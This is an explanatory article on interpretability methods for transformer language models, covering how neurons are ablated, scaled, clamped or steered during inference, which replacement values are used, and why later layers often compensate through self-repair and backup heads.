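# Ablating and scaling neurons in a running language model, and how these interventions fail

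## What does it mean to change a neuron while a language model is running?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and turns the last of them into a probability for every possible next piece. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation, and these stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with every input. Anyone with access to the running program can therefore alter the model's behaviour without retraining it, by overwriting some activations before the rest of the computation uses them. Researchers switch off individual units, called neurons, multiply their activity, or add a fixed vector to the model's internal state. These changes leave the weights intact, so the model returns to its original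 behaviour when the researchers stop.

### The parts of the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every vector and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, a term that became common after *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

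Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. It expands the incoming vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a matrix called the down-projection to shrink the list back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the long list, after the nonlinear function and before the down-projection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open text-and-image model tested in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), has a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide and 18,944 neurons in each of its 28 layers, or about 530,000 in all.

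In that model, as in many others, the neurons are the product of two branches:

a = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)  
output = W_down a

Here x is the incoming vector, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The second branch can be positive or negative, so a neuron's activation can have either sign.

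Each neuron has a write direction, v, which is its column of the down-projection matrix. The block's output is the sum of all the write directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The activation changes from token to token but v stays fixed, so a neuron can only move the residual stream along v or, when its activation is negative, in the opposite direction.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and so gives every token a score, or logit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, spell out what one neuron contributes directly: its activation times the inner product of v with the token's stored vector. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities:

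p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If an intervention raises the top score from 2 to 3, the probabilities become about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the other two tokens become less likely even though their scores stay the same. Changing a neuron in an early layer also has indirect effects, because every later layer computes its output from the changed residual stream.

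The model also normalizes the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward part, and again before computing the scores, which complicates this sum of contributions. Liu (2026), writing about steering in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, describes how normalization discards the length of the residual stream vector and keeps its direction. Two residual streams that point the same way therefore give the next layer practically the same input, even if one is ten times as long.

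### The operations

An intervention on a neuron replaces its activation a with another number a′ and leaves the rest of the layer alone.

Ablation sets a′ to a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero or the neuron's average over many texts, and the choice of value can affect the result. Scaling sets a′ = s·a, where many papers write α instead of s. A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 switches it off, values in between weaken it, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values reverse its sign. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of neurons that predict made-up answers, used factors from 0 to 3. An additive shift sets a′ = a + Δ. Clamping holds the activation at a chosen value, a′ = c, or within a chosen range, such as at or above a floor, a′ = max(a, c).

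Under each of these the neuron's write to the residual stream goes from a·v to a′·v. Let h be the residual stream just after the layer, with the neuron's normal contribution already in it. The intervention then adds (a′ − a)·v to h. For scaling, a′ − a is s·a − a, so

h′ = h + (s − 1)·a·v

Scaling a neuron is therefore the same as adding a multiple of its write direction to the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream h has only two entries and equals (4, 7), the neuron's activation is 2, and its write direction is (0, 3). The neuron contributed 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6), so without it the stream would be (4, 1).

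| Operation | New activation | Vector added to h | New residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1) | 2 | (0, 0) | (4, 7) |
| Zero ablation (s = 0) | 0 | (0, −6) | (4, 1) |
| Ablation to an average of 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, −4.5) | (4, 2.5) |
| Amplification, s = 3 | 6 | (0, 12) | (4, 19) |
| Sign reversal, s = −1 | −2 | (0, −12) | (4, −5) |
| Additive shift, Δ = 3 | 5 | (0, 9) | (4, 16) |
| Clamp at c = 5 | 5 | (0, 9) | (4, 16) |

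The shift and the clamp give the same result here only because the activation is 2. On a token where it is 0, scaling adds nothing for any value of s, the shift still adds (0, 9), and the clamp adds (0, 15). Scaling amplifies or reduces the neuron's existing activation, a shift adds the same amount on every input, and a clamp removes the neuron's response to the input.

Normalization makes these changes affect even the first entry, which the neuron never writes to and which stays at 4 in every row of the table. The simplest form of normalization divides each vector by its length, which turns (4, 7) into about (0.50, 0.87) and (4, 19) into about (0.21, 0.98). Amplifying the neuron therefore more than halves the first entry that later layers receive, weakening whatever information that entry carried.

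The equation for h′ is exact only when the feed-forward output is added directly to the residual stream. Liu points out that Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models normalize the block's output before adding it, which limits how far one neuron can move the stream. In these models, setting the neuron's activation is not equivalent to adding its write direction by hand.

Papers also differ on which value they treat as the neuron. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, intervene on the output of the SiLU branch, before it is multiplied by the second branch. Scaling the SiLU output by s has the same effect as scaling the product by s. But adding Δ to the SiLU output changes the neuron's activation by Δ times the value of the second branch. The same shift can therefore have a large effect on one token and a small effect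 on the next, and its direction reverses whenever the second branch is negative.

Steering vectors skip the neurons and act on the residual stream itself:

h′ = h + α·v

Now the steering vector v is any direction the researcher chooses, and the steering coefficient α sets how far to move along it, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In the example above, adding 2 × (1, 0) gives (6, 7), which no setting of that one neuron could produce. Shifting a neuron by Δ is the special case where v is the neuron's write direction and α = Δ.

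Researchers often compute a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the model was shown photographs that human annotators had labelled as fearful or threatening, and others labelled as neutral. The "fear" direction is the difference between the model's average residual streams on the two sets, in layers 22 to 24. It is scaled so that a coefficient of α = 1 adds exactly one such difference. A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies, because the same coefficient makes a larger change when the vector is longer.

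### Hooks, token positions and weights

A programmer intervenes by attaching a hook, a small function that the software runs whenever the computation reaches a given point. A hook placed just before the down-projection changes chosen entries in the layer's activations and passes them on. A hook on the output of the whole layer can add a steering vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses both kinds. To test the code before measuring anything else, the researchers confirmed that at s = 1 and α = 0 the hooked model's scores matched those of the model without hooks bit for bit, as they should.

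A hook also needs a rule for which token positions to change. The model first processes the whole prompt and then runs once more for each token it generates, so an intervention can act on the prompt, on the generated text or on both. The main experiments in *FearCaut-Qwen* act on both, as do those in *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which add a constant Δ to a single neuron at every position. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes activations only at the positions where the behaviour under study appears. Two experiments with the same scaling factor can therefore change activations by quite different total amounts, so a comparison between them has to account for the positions.

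A constant scaling factor does not need a hook at all. Since (s·a)·v equals a·(s·v), multiplying the neuron's column in the down-projection matrix by s has the same effect as multiplying its activation. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, give every feed-forward neuron its own factor and fold all the factors into the matrices in this way:

new W_down = W_down · diag(s₁, s₂, s₃, …)

where diag(…) is a matrix with the factors along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited model has the same size and runs at the same speed as the original. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) applies the same idea to neurons linked to safe behaviour, and also to attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part, by scaling their output matrices. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, describe a single experiment in both ways, once as multiplying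 activations and once as scaling weights, which is legitimate because the two give the same result.

The edit can be as small as multiplying one neuron's column by a negative number. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made this edit to Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that tended to repeat itself endlessly when a user asked for a long factual list. It stopped the loops on the prompts they had used to find the neuron.

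A scaling factor s folded into a neuron's weight column applies at every position, including those in the prompt. A constant shift or steering vector would instead need a constant term added to the layer's output. A clamp cannot become a fixed weight, because its correction depends on the current activation. Dividing the column by s undoes the edit, unless s is 0, which erases the column.

### Where the practice came from and what it is for

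In the 2010s researchers searched smaller networks for single units with a recognisable meaning. In 2017 OpenAI reported one in a network trained only to predict the next character of product reviews. The unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and holding it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In 2022 Dai and colleagues reported "knowledge neurons" in transformers, which are feed-forward neurons tied to particular facts. Cavus and colleagues note that later work questioned whether interventions on these neurons locate knowledge or act through something more diffuse. Activation addition, which adds a direction to the model's internal state as it runs, followed in 2023. Lazaridis and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues and Zou and colleagues with developing this kind of steering.

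One reason to change a neuron is to find out what it causes. If a neuron is more active when a model invents an answer, it may help produce the invention or only be correlated with it. Researchers can't tell which from observation alone, but they can by changing the neuron while keeping the prompt and everything else fixed. Ahmad and colleagues call ablation a standard tool for understanding the inside of models, though much of their paper is about how it can mislead.

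The other reason is control. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, trains the model towards one fixed target, whereas a researcher can raise or lower a coefficient between requests. Park and colleagues wanted this for investment advice, where a suitable leaning towards buying or selling depends on the client. Shifting one neuron moved that leaning in a consistent direction in each of five open models.

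Both uses would be simpler if each neuron responded to only one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a neuron is active on both rude language and chemical formulas, a researcher who switches it off to make the model more polite also weakens the model's chemistry, because the neuron adds the same write direction in both cases. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the loss of general ability under steering to this overlap.

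A large change can push a neuron's activation out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the model produces on ordinary text. A neuron that normally stays between −1 and 4 is out of distribution at 40. The residual stream can also be out of distribution when each of its numbers looks normal, if those numbers never occur together. The later layers were trained on the states that ordinary text produces, so they may not behave sensibly on others.

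In the layers that *FearCaut-Qwen* steered, the residual stream had an average length of about 244 to 391, while the fear direction had a length of only 33 to 59. The researchers considered defining α = 1 as a push as long as the residual stream, but rejected this because the push would be about seven times larger than any difference between fearful and neutral scenes in their data. They expected it to produce degenerate text. Small values can also be unusual, as zero is for a neuron whose activation stays around 3 on every input.

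## What value should replace a neuron that is switched off?

A neuron that a researcher has switched off still needs a value, because the down-projection always multiplies its write direction v by some number. Zero is the simplest choice, since it requires no data and removes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. But nothing in training makes zero a neuron's default value. Li and Subramani (2026) used zero in the main experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* but called it arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

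Suppose a neuron's activation stays near 5 on ordinary text. The later layers then receive about 5·v from it at every token, where v is the neuron's output vector, and training has fitted their weights to that nearly constant contribution. Setting the activation to 0 removes any information it carries about the current input, but it also subtracts about 5·v at every token. If accuracy falls, the researcher can't tell from this one test which change caused the drop.

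*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots the activations of neurons in the attention layers of RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. Most followed a roughly symmetric curve around zero, but a few did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. The study left out feed-forward neurons because their activation function favours positive values, which complicates the analysis. These proportions may therefore not hold for feed-forward neurons, which are the ones most of the other studies switch off.

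### The candidates

Let x be the current input. Researchers have used at least seven choices for the new activation a′.

| Replacement | New activation a′ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole contribution, including its constant part | Nothing |
| Mean | Average activation over a reference set of texts | Differences between inputs | Whatever is the same across the reference set |
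| Gaussian noise | a + σ·ε, with ε drawn from a bell curve of width 1 | Distinctions smaller than the noise | A blurred copy of a |
| Resampled | Activation on another input, drawn at random | Information about x | A natural value, with information about the other input |
| Counterfactual | Activation on an input paired with x | The detail in which the pair differs | Everything the pair has in common |
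| Optimal constant | The constant that gives the smallest average loss | Differences between inputs | A compromise that suits most inputs |
| Peak | The most frequent activation in a reference set | Differences between inputs | The neuron's usual level |

The mean depends on which texts the researcher averages over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that replacing an activation with a mean or resampled value deletes only the information that varies across the texts used to compute or sample that value. Suppose a neuron is active on all arithmetic problems and on nothing else. Its mean over arithmetic problems is close to its usual activation on them, so substituting that mean changes almost nothing, and the neuron looks unimportant for arithmetic. Its mean over general text is close to its inactive level, so substituting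 that mean removes the signal that the prompt is about arithmetic.

Researchers can also average activations separately for each token position. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) did this over 20,000 prompts. When setting activations to zero, they left the first position unchanged because it holds the same marker in every prompt.

Adding Gaussian noise is the only method in the table that starts from the true activation and disturbs it. Li and Janson attribute its use on language models to Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 added noise to the vectors of the words naming a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a spread three times the natural one. In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this noise lowered the average probability of the correct fact from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing the same vectors with a single trained constant lowered it to 8.7%,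 which suggests that the noise left some information about the subject in them.

A counterfactual value has to come from a second prompt that closely matches the first. For "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", the second prompt might be "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart. Someone has to design such pairs for every task, and many behaviours have no obvious pair.

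Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, the mean, the peak, the optimal constant and values resampled from independent inputs all qualify. Noise and counterfactual values do not, because they still depend on the input. A counterfactual activation, for example, may carry useful information about the input through the words the two prompts share.

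### How far each value moves the neuron

Suppose a neuron's activations on six reference tokens are 4.8, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.2 and 8.0. The activation is usually near 5 but rises on one token, perhaps a date. The mean is 5.5 and the most frequent value is 5.0. The table shows a′ − a, the multiple of v that each replacement adds to the residual stream.

| Replacement | a′ | Change on a usual token (a = 5) | Change on the date (a = 8) | Average squared change over the six tokens |
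|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −8 | 31.5 |
| Mean | 5.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 1.3 |
| Peak | 5.0 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Resampled, if the draw is 5.2 | 5.2 | +0.2 | −2.8 | 2.5, over all draws |
| Resampled, if the draw is 8.0 | 8.0 | +3 | 0 | 2.5, over all draws |

The neuron's activation is about 8 on dates and 5 on other tokens, so its information about the date is the difference of 3. Setting it to zero removes that difference and also subtracts 5 on every token. On an ordinary token, replacing the activation with its mean or with the peak of its distribution barely changes the residual stream, while replacing it with zero shifts the stream by more than the neuron's whole natural range. Resampling sometimes gives an ordinary token an activation typical of a date.

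The last column follows from two formulas. For any constant c,

average squared change = variance + (c − mean)²

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean gives an average squared change equal to the variance, which measures how widely the activations spread and is 1.26 here. Replacing it with zero adds the square of the mean, 5.5² = 30.25. Resampling gives twice the variance, because both the old value and the new one vary. When a neuron's mean is near zero, the formulas give similar changes for zero, the mean and the peak, and a larger one for resampling. A larger change doesn't necessarily do more damage, because the damage depends on how the later layers use the neuron.

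Pochinkov and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the paper that introduced peak ablation. This method sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaces the neuron's value with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reasoned that a neuron has a default level when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from that level adds noise to the residual stream. To test this, they switched off randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% and measured how often the model's top guess for the next word was right.

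Mistral 7B, an open language model, had an accuracy of 60.1% when intact. With half of its attention neurons switched off, its accuracy was 51.3% when they were set to peak values, 49.7% when set to means and 48.0% when set to zero. Resampled values gave 17.9% to 27.0%, depending on whether they came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. With 90% switched off, peak values still gave the highest accuracy, at 11.7%, compared with 10.8% for means and 9.5% for zeros.

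The peak did not do better everywhere. In RoBERTa the order was the same at 50%, but at 90% zero scored 11.2% and the peak 6.4%. In a vision transformer, which classifies images, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. The peak is thus a small improvement over zero as a default for attention neurons. The experiment is weaker evidence about the unusual neurons for which the peak should matter most, because it averages over a random selection that includes few of them.

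### Removing information or inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a neuron's value can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input x that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model treat x as some other input, or it may be inconsistent with the other neurons' values and give later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

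They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. When the component is intact, the classifier puts probability 1 on the correct label. If the classifier lost the component's information and handled the loss sensibly, it would give each label 50%. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, would then be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier loses the same information but also receives a false answer, so it puts probability 1 on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

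Optimal ablation is their attempt to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It uses the constant

c\* = the c that minimises the average KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions with a′ = c

No total ablation has a lower average loss than replacing the neuron's value with the optimal constant. Any replacement that is independent of the input is a random choice among constants, so its average loss is an average of those constants' losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Like zero, mean and resampled values, the optimal constant gives the model no information about the input, so any extra loss under those values is due to spoofing.

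The mean is the best constant in the special case where the loss is a squared distance and the output depends linearly on the activation, with a slope unrelated to the activation's value. Transformers are generally far from linear. In the example above, suppose the later layers react only when the neuron exceeds 7. Then 5.5, 5.0 and any other value below 7 are equally good, and each gives normal behaviour on five of the six tokens. If a neuron is −3 half the time and 3 the other half, its mean is 0, which never occurs and may be a poor choice.

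There is no formula for c\*, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it in small steps by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They tested it on GPT-2-small with sentences that repeat one of two names and should continue with the other. For example, "Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives an apple to" should be followed by "John". They ablated each of the 156 attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under the mean. By their argument, about 89% of the typical zero-ablation loss in this test came from spoofing.

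These are heads and blocks, which output whole vectors, so a constant can be unsuitable in many more ways than it can for a single neuron. We can't apply the percentages to single neurons, though the inequality still holds.

Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. A component that normally conveys exact information about the input may have no value that later layers would treat as "unknown", so some spoofing remains. The best constant for a component depends on which others are ablated with it, so a researcher has to train the constants again for each group. Li and Janson also concede that a constant chosen to keep the loss low may activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping idle mechanisms would waste capacity.

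### Why counterfactual values give the largest drops

The most direct comparison on individual feed-forward neurons comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They built 46 tasks out of paired prompts with different correct answers, and ranked each model's neurons for each task by

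score = (activation on the original − activation on the pair) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. They then replaced the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

In the main experiments, on six models, the team replaced each neuron's value with its counterfactual value. They avoided zero because it can lie outside a neuron's natural range and cause drops in accuracy unrelated to the neuron's function. As a check, they repeated the experiment with means and zeros on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model where 0.1% of the neurons is about 1,770. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks in the same domain, with the fall on tasks from the other three domains in brackets.

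| Neurons selected for | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

With every replacement method, neurons selected for a domain matter more for that domain than for the others. The size of the effect depends on the method, and counterfactual values cause drops two to eight times as large as those from means or zeros. The most affected domain also changes, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean values to language under zeros.

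Han and colleagues explain the large drops by saying that a counterfactual value is "actively misleading" as well as uninformative. Suppose the model prefers "are" to "is" by 3 logits after "The keys on the table", and the selected neurons supply 2 of them relative to their average level. Replacing the neurons' values with their means leaves a preference of 1, and the model still answers correctly. On the singular prompt, the same neurons favour "is" by 2 relative to their average. Substituting their values from that prompt changes the preference to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model answers "is". The counterfactual values shift the preference only twice as far as the means do, but they can reduce accuracy by much more than twice as much, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips.

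The team's selection method also favours the counterfactual test, because it scores each neuron with a linear estimate of the effect of replacing its activation with the one from the counterfactual prompt. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. The team therefore tested mean and zero ablation on neurons chosen for a different intervention, so smaller drops were to be expected.

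The counterfactual drops show that the model's answer follows these neurons when they carry the wrong signal, but not that the model needs them to answer correctly. For physical reasoning, accuracy falls by 14.9 points when the neurons carry the wrong signal and by 1.8 when they are set to their averages, so other parts of the model, or later layers that compensate for the loss, are evidently enough for most questions. Calling these neurons "important" without naming the replacement value leaves it unclear whether they can change the answer or are needed for a correct one.

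Counterfactual replacement is not always the harshest method. In Li and Janson's experiment, only the optimal constant was milder, causing 88.9% as much loss as counterfactual replacement for the median component. Their paired prompts replaced the names with random different ones, so that no name appeared twice and the sentence no longer had a correct continuation. These pairs remove the clue without pointing to a particular wrong answer, whereas each pair in the domain study points to one. This difference is probably the main reason for the opposite results, although the two studies also used different measures, loss in Li and Janson's and accuracy in the domain study.

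### Does the choice change the conclusion?

The replacement value may matter little when comparing groups of neurons. Li and Subramani looked for circuits, the sets of model parts responsible for a task, in five open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, true-or-false logic and school science questions. One version of the circuits consisted of individual feed-forward neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They zeroed each circuit, then repeated the experiment with means computed for each token position over altered versions of the task's prompts.

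Li and Subramani picked the neurons with two standard ranking methods. The accuracy drops under zero and mean replacement correlated at 0.86 for the first method and 0.80 for the second. They also measured how much more damage each circuit caused than a random set of neurons of the same size, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. This excess damage was 0.49 under both replacements for the first method, and 0.50 under zero and 0.45 under the mean for the second. Subtracting the random set's damage probably helps the two replacements agree, because it cancels out the harm that zeroing does to any group of neurons.

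The agreement was looser in individual models. In Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, the excess damage for the second ranking method fell from 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.36 with mean ablation. The circuits also looked more specific to their own tasks with mean ablation. For the first ranking method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance by 36.1 points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points more with zero ablation. One possible reason is that zeroing any task's neurons also removes constant contributions that other tasks rely on.

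The choice of replacement value can also change whether a connection counts as part of a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. At each position it outputs the proportion of the characters so far that are "x". One of its internal connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another input, which contains the same position information, so the model works as before. Zero ablation removes that information and the model fails, so only zero ablation identifies the connection as part of the circuit.

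Earlier researchers had treated the circuit found by zero ablation as correct and used it to grade three automatic search methods, all of which used resampling or an approximation to it. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit found by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

The size of the reference set also matters. Miller and colleagues revisited the known GPT-2 circuit for the two-name sentences by ablating everything outside it and measuring what share of the intact model's preference for the right name survived. That share rose steadily as they computed the mean over more prompts, and it was lower with resampled values than with means.

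### Matching the value to the question

Setting a neuron to zero has exactly the same effect as deleting it permanently to make a model smaller, because removing its column from the down-projection leaves nothing in its place. It often works better to remove the column and add c·v to the layer's output as a fixed term, where c is the mean, the peak or the optimal constant. This adds almost no computation. Zero is also a fair test if the model was trained with dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, and the dropout covered the neurons in question, because later layers then learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson warn that such training also spreads each computation over more components, which makes the components harder to study.

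The optimal constant is the best replacement value for measuring how much a model needs the information in a neuron. The mean takes less compute to find but can overstate that need. Zero did worst of the three in the GPT-2-small test. Its ranking of components correlated at 0.59 with the ranking under counterfactual values, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

Counterfactual values suit the narrower question of whether a neuron carries one particular distinction, such as singular or plural. Pairs of prompts with opposite answers measure how strongly the neuron can steer the model to the wrong answer, while neutral pairs come closer to measuring what the model loses without the neuron. Resampling is suitable when no natural pair exists and the researcher wants to insert a value that the neuron really takes. A single draw can be misleading, so researchers should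 average the results of many draws. Noise leaves an unknown amount of information behind, so it is useful mainly for hiding part of an input.

For the two-name sentences, Miller and colleagues recommend zero if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and the mean over those sentences if it only needs to explain which name the model chooses. A mean over general text may be a compromise, because it removes the context without forcing the neuron to zero.

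Running both zero and mean ablation on the same neuron takes little compute and helps interpret either result. If zero ablation does great damage and ablating to the mean over general text does almost none, the model relies on the neuron's constant contribution and hardly at all on how the neuron responds to the input.

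## Why can switching off neurons do nothing, or destroy the whole model?

A model often uses a neuron even though switching it off barely changes the output, because later parts of the model can make up for what is missing. But in many models, switching off three or four particular units turns fluent text into gibberish, while switching off hundreds of others does little.

### How later layers make up for a missing part

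Ablating a part of the model removes both its direct contribution to the next token's score, called its direct effect, and its influence through later layers. The score would fall by exactly the direct effect if no later layer depended on the part, and by more if later layers built on it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They computed each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. The score usually fell by less than the direct effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Some feed-forward layers, which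 normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less once the attention layer was ablated.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already reported "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. The effect got its name from the 2023 experiment, which showed it in a much larger model. That model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout could not explain why the model tolerated missing parts.

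Researchers now call the effect self-repair and measure it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the part's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this repair happens because a later part stops cancelling the ablated part's output, not because another part replaces it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes an early part that adds x to a token's score and a later part that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early part removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though the early part's direct effect was x. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the two-name sentences to two attention heads that work this way.

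Normalization can also repair the score when no later part responds. If S is the scale by which the last normalization divides the residual stream, and S′ is that scale after the ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation shortens the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalization offsets 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Across several models, they estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

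### How large and reliable the compensation is

Rushing and Nanda also tested self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text rather than chosen prompts. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, and the prediction improved. The neurons responsible also varied by token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

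Compensation can still be nearly complete on a narrow task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the two-name sentences in GPT-2 small, where three heads do most of the copying of the right name. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and ablating the three heads changed this margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together.

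The backup heads look unimportant while the three main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the backups (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

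Larger models seem to repair less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They matched the damage by the size of the direct contribution removed. They then repeated the ablation with the responding parts frozen at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate. The table gives the results for three of the models, in logits.

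| Model | Contribution removed | Margin lost | Margin lost, backups frozen | Margin lost, backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest made up only about a third. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the small model has more suppression to release. Freezing the backups increased the loss at every size, so they still compensate in the large models. This study and the work on GPT-2 small use the same kind of templated sentence, so the trend may not hold for other abilities.

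In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weight matrices and scored the resulting text for symptoms of language loss. In models with about 1 billion parameters, 59% of responses after feed-forward damage showed at least one symptom. At 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. But they did not match the size of the contribution removed, and one layer probably contributes a smaller share of the computation in a larger model, which may explain the difference.

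### Do backups switch on, or were they already working?

The word "backup" suggests a part that waits for a failure. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two feed-forward neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the activation of these core neurons in steps. A setting of λ = 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. For each later unit they measured the contribution to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

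contribution = own + γ · λ

Of the 81 later units the core could affect, 68 followed a sloping line, whereas a unit that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. For 52 of the 68, the slope γ was negative, so the unit's contribution rose as the core's signal fell. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ to within a median of 9% of each unit's range.

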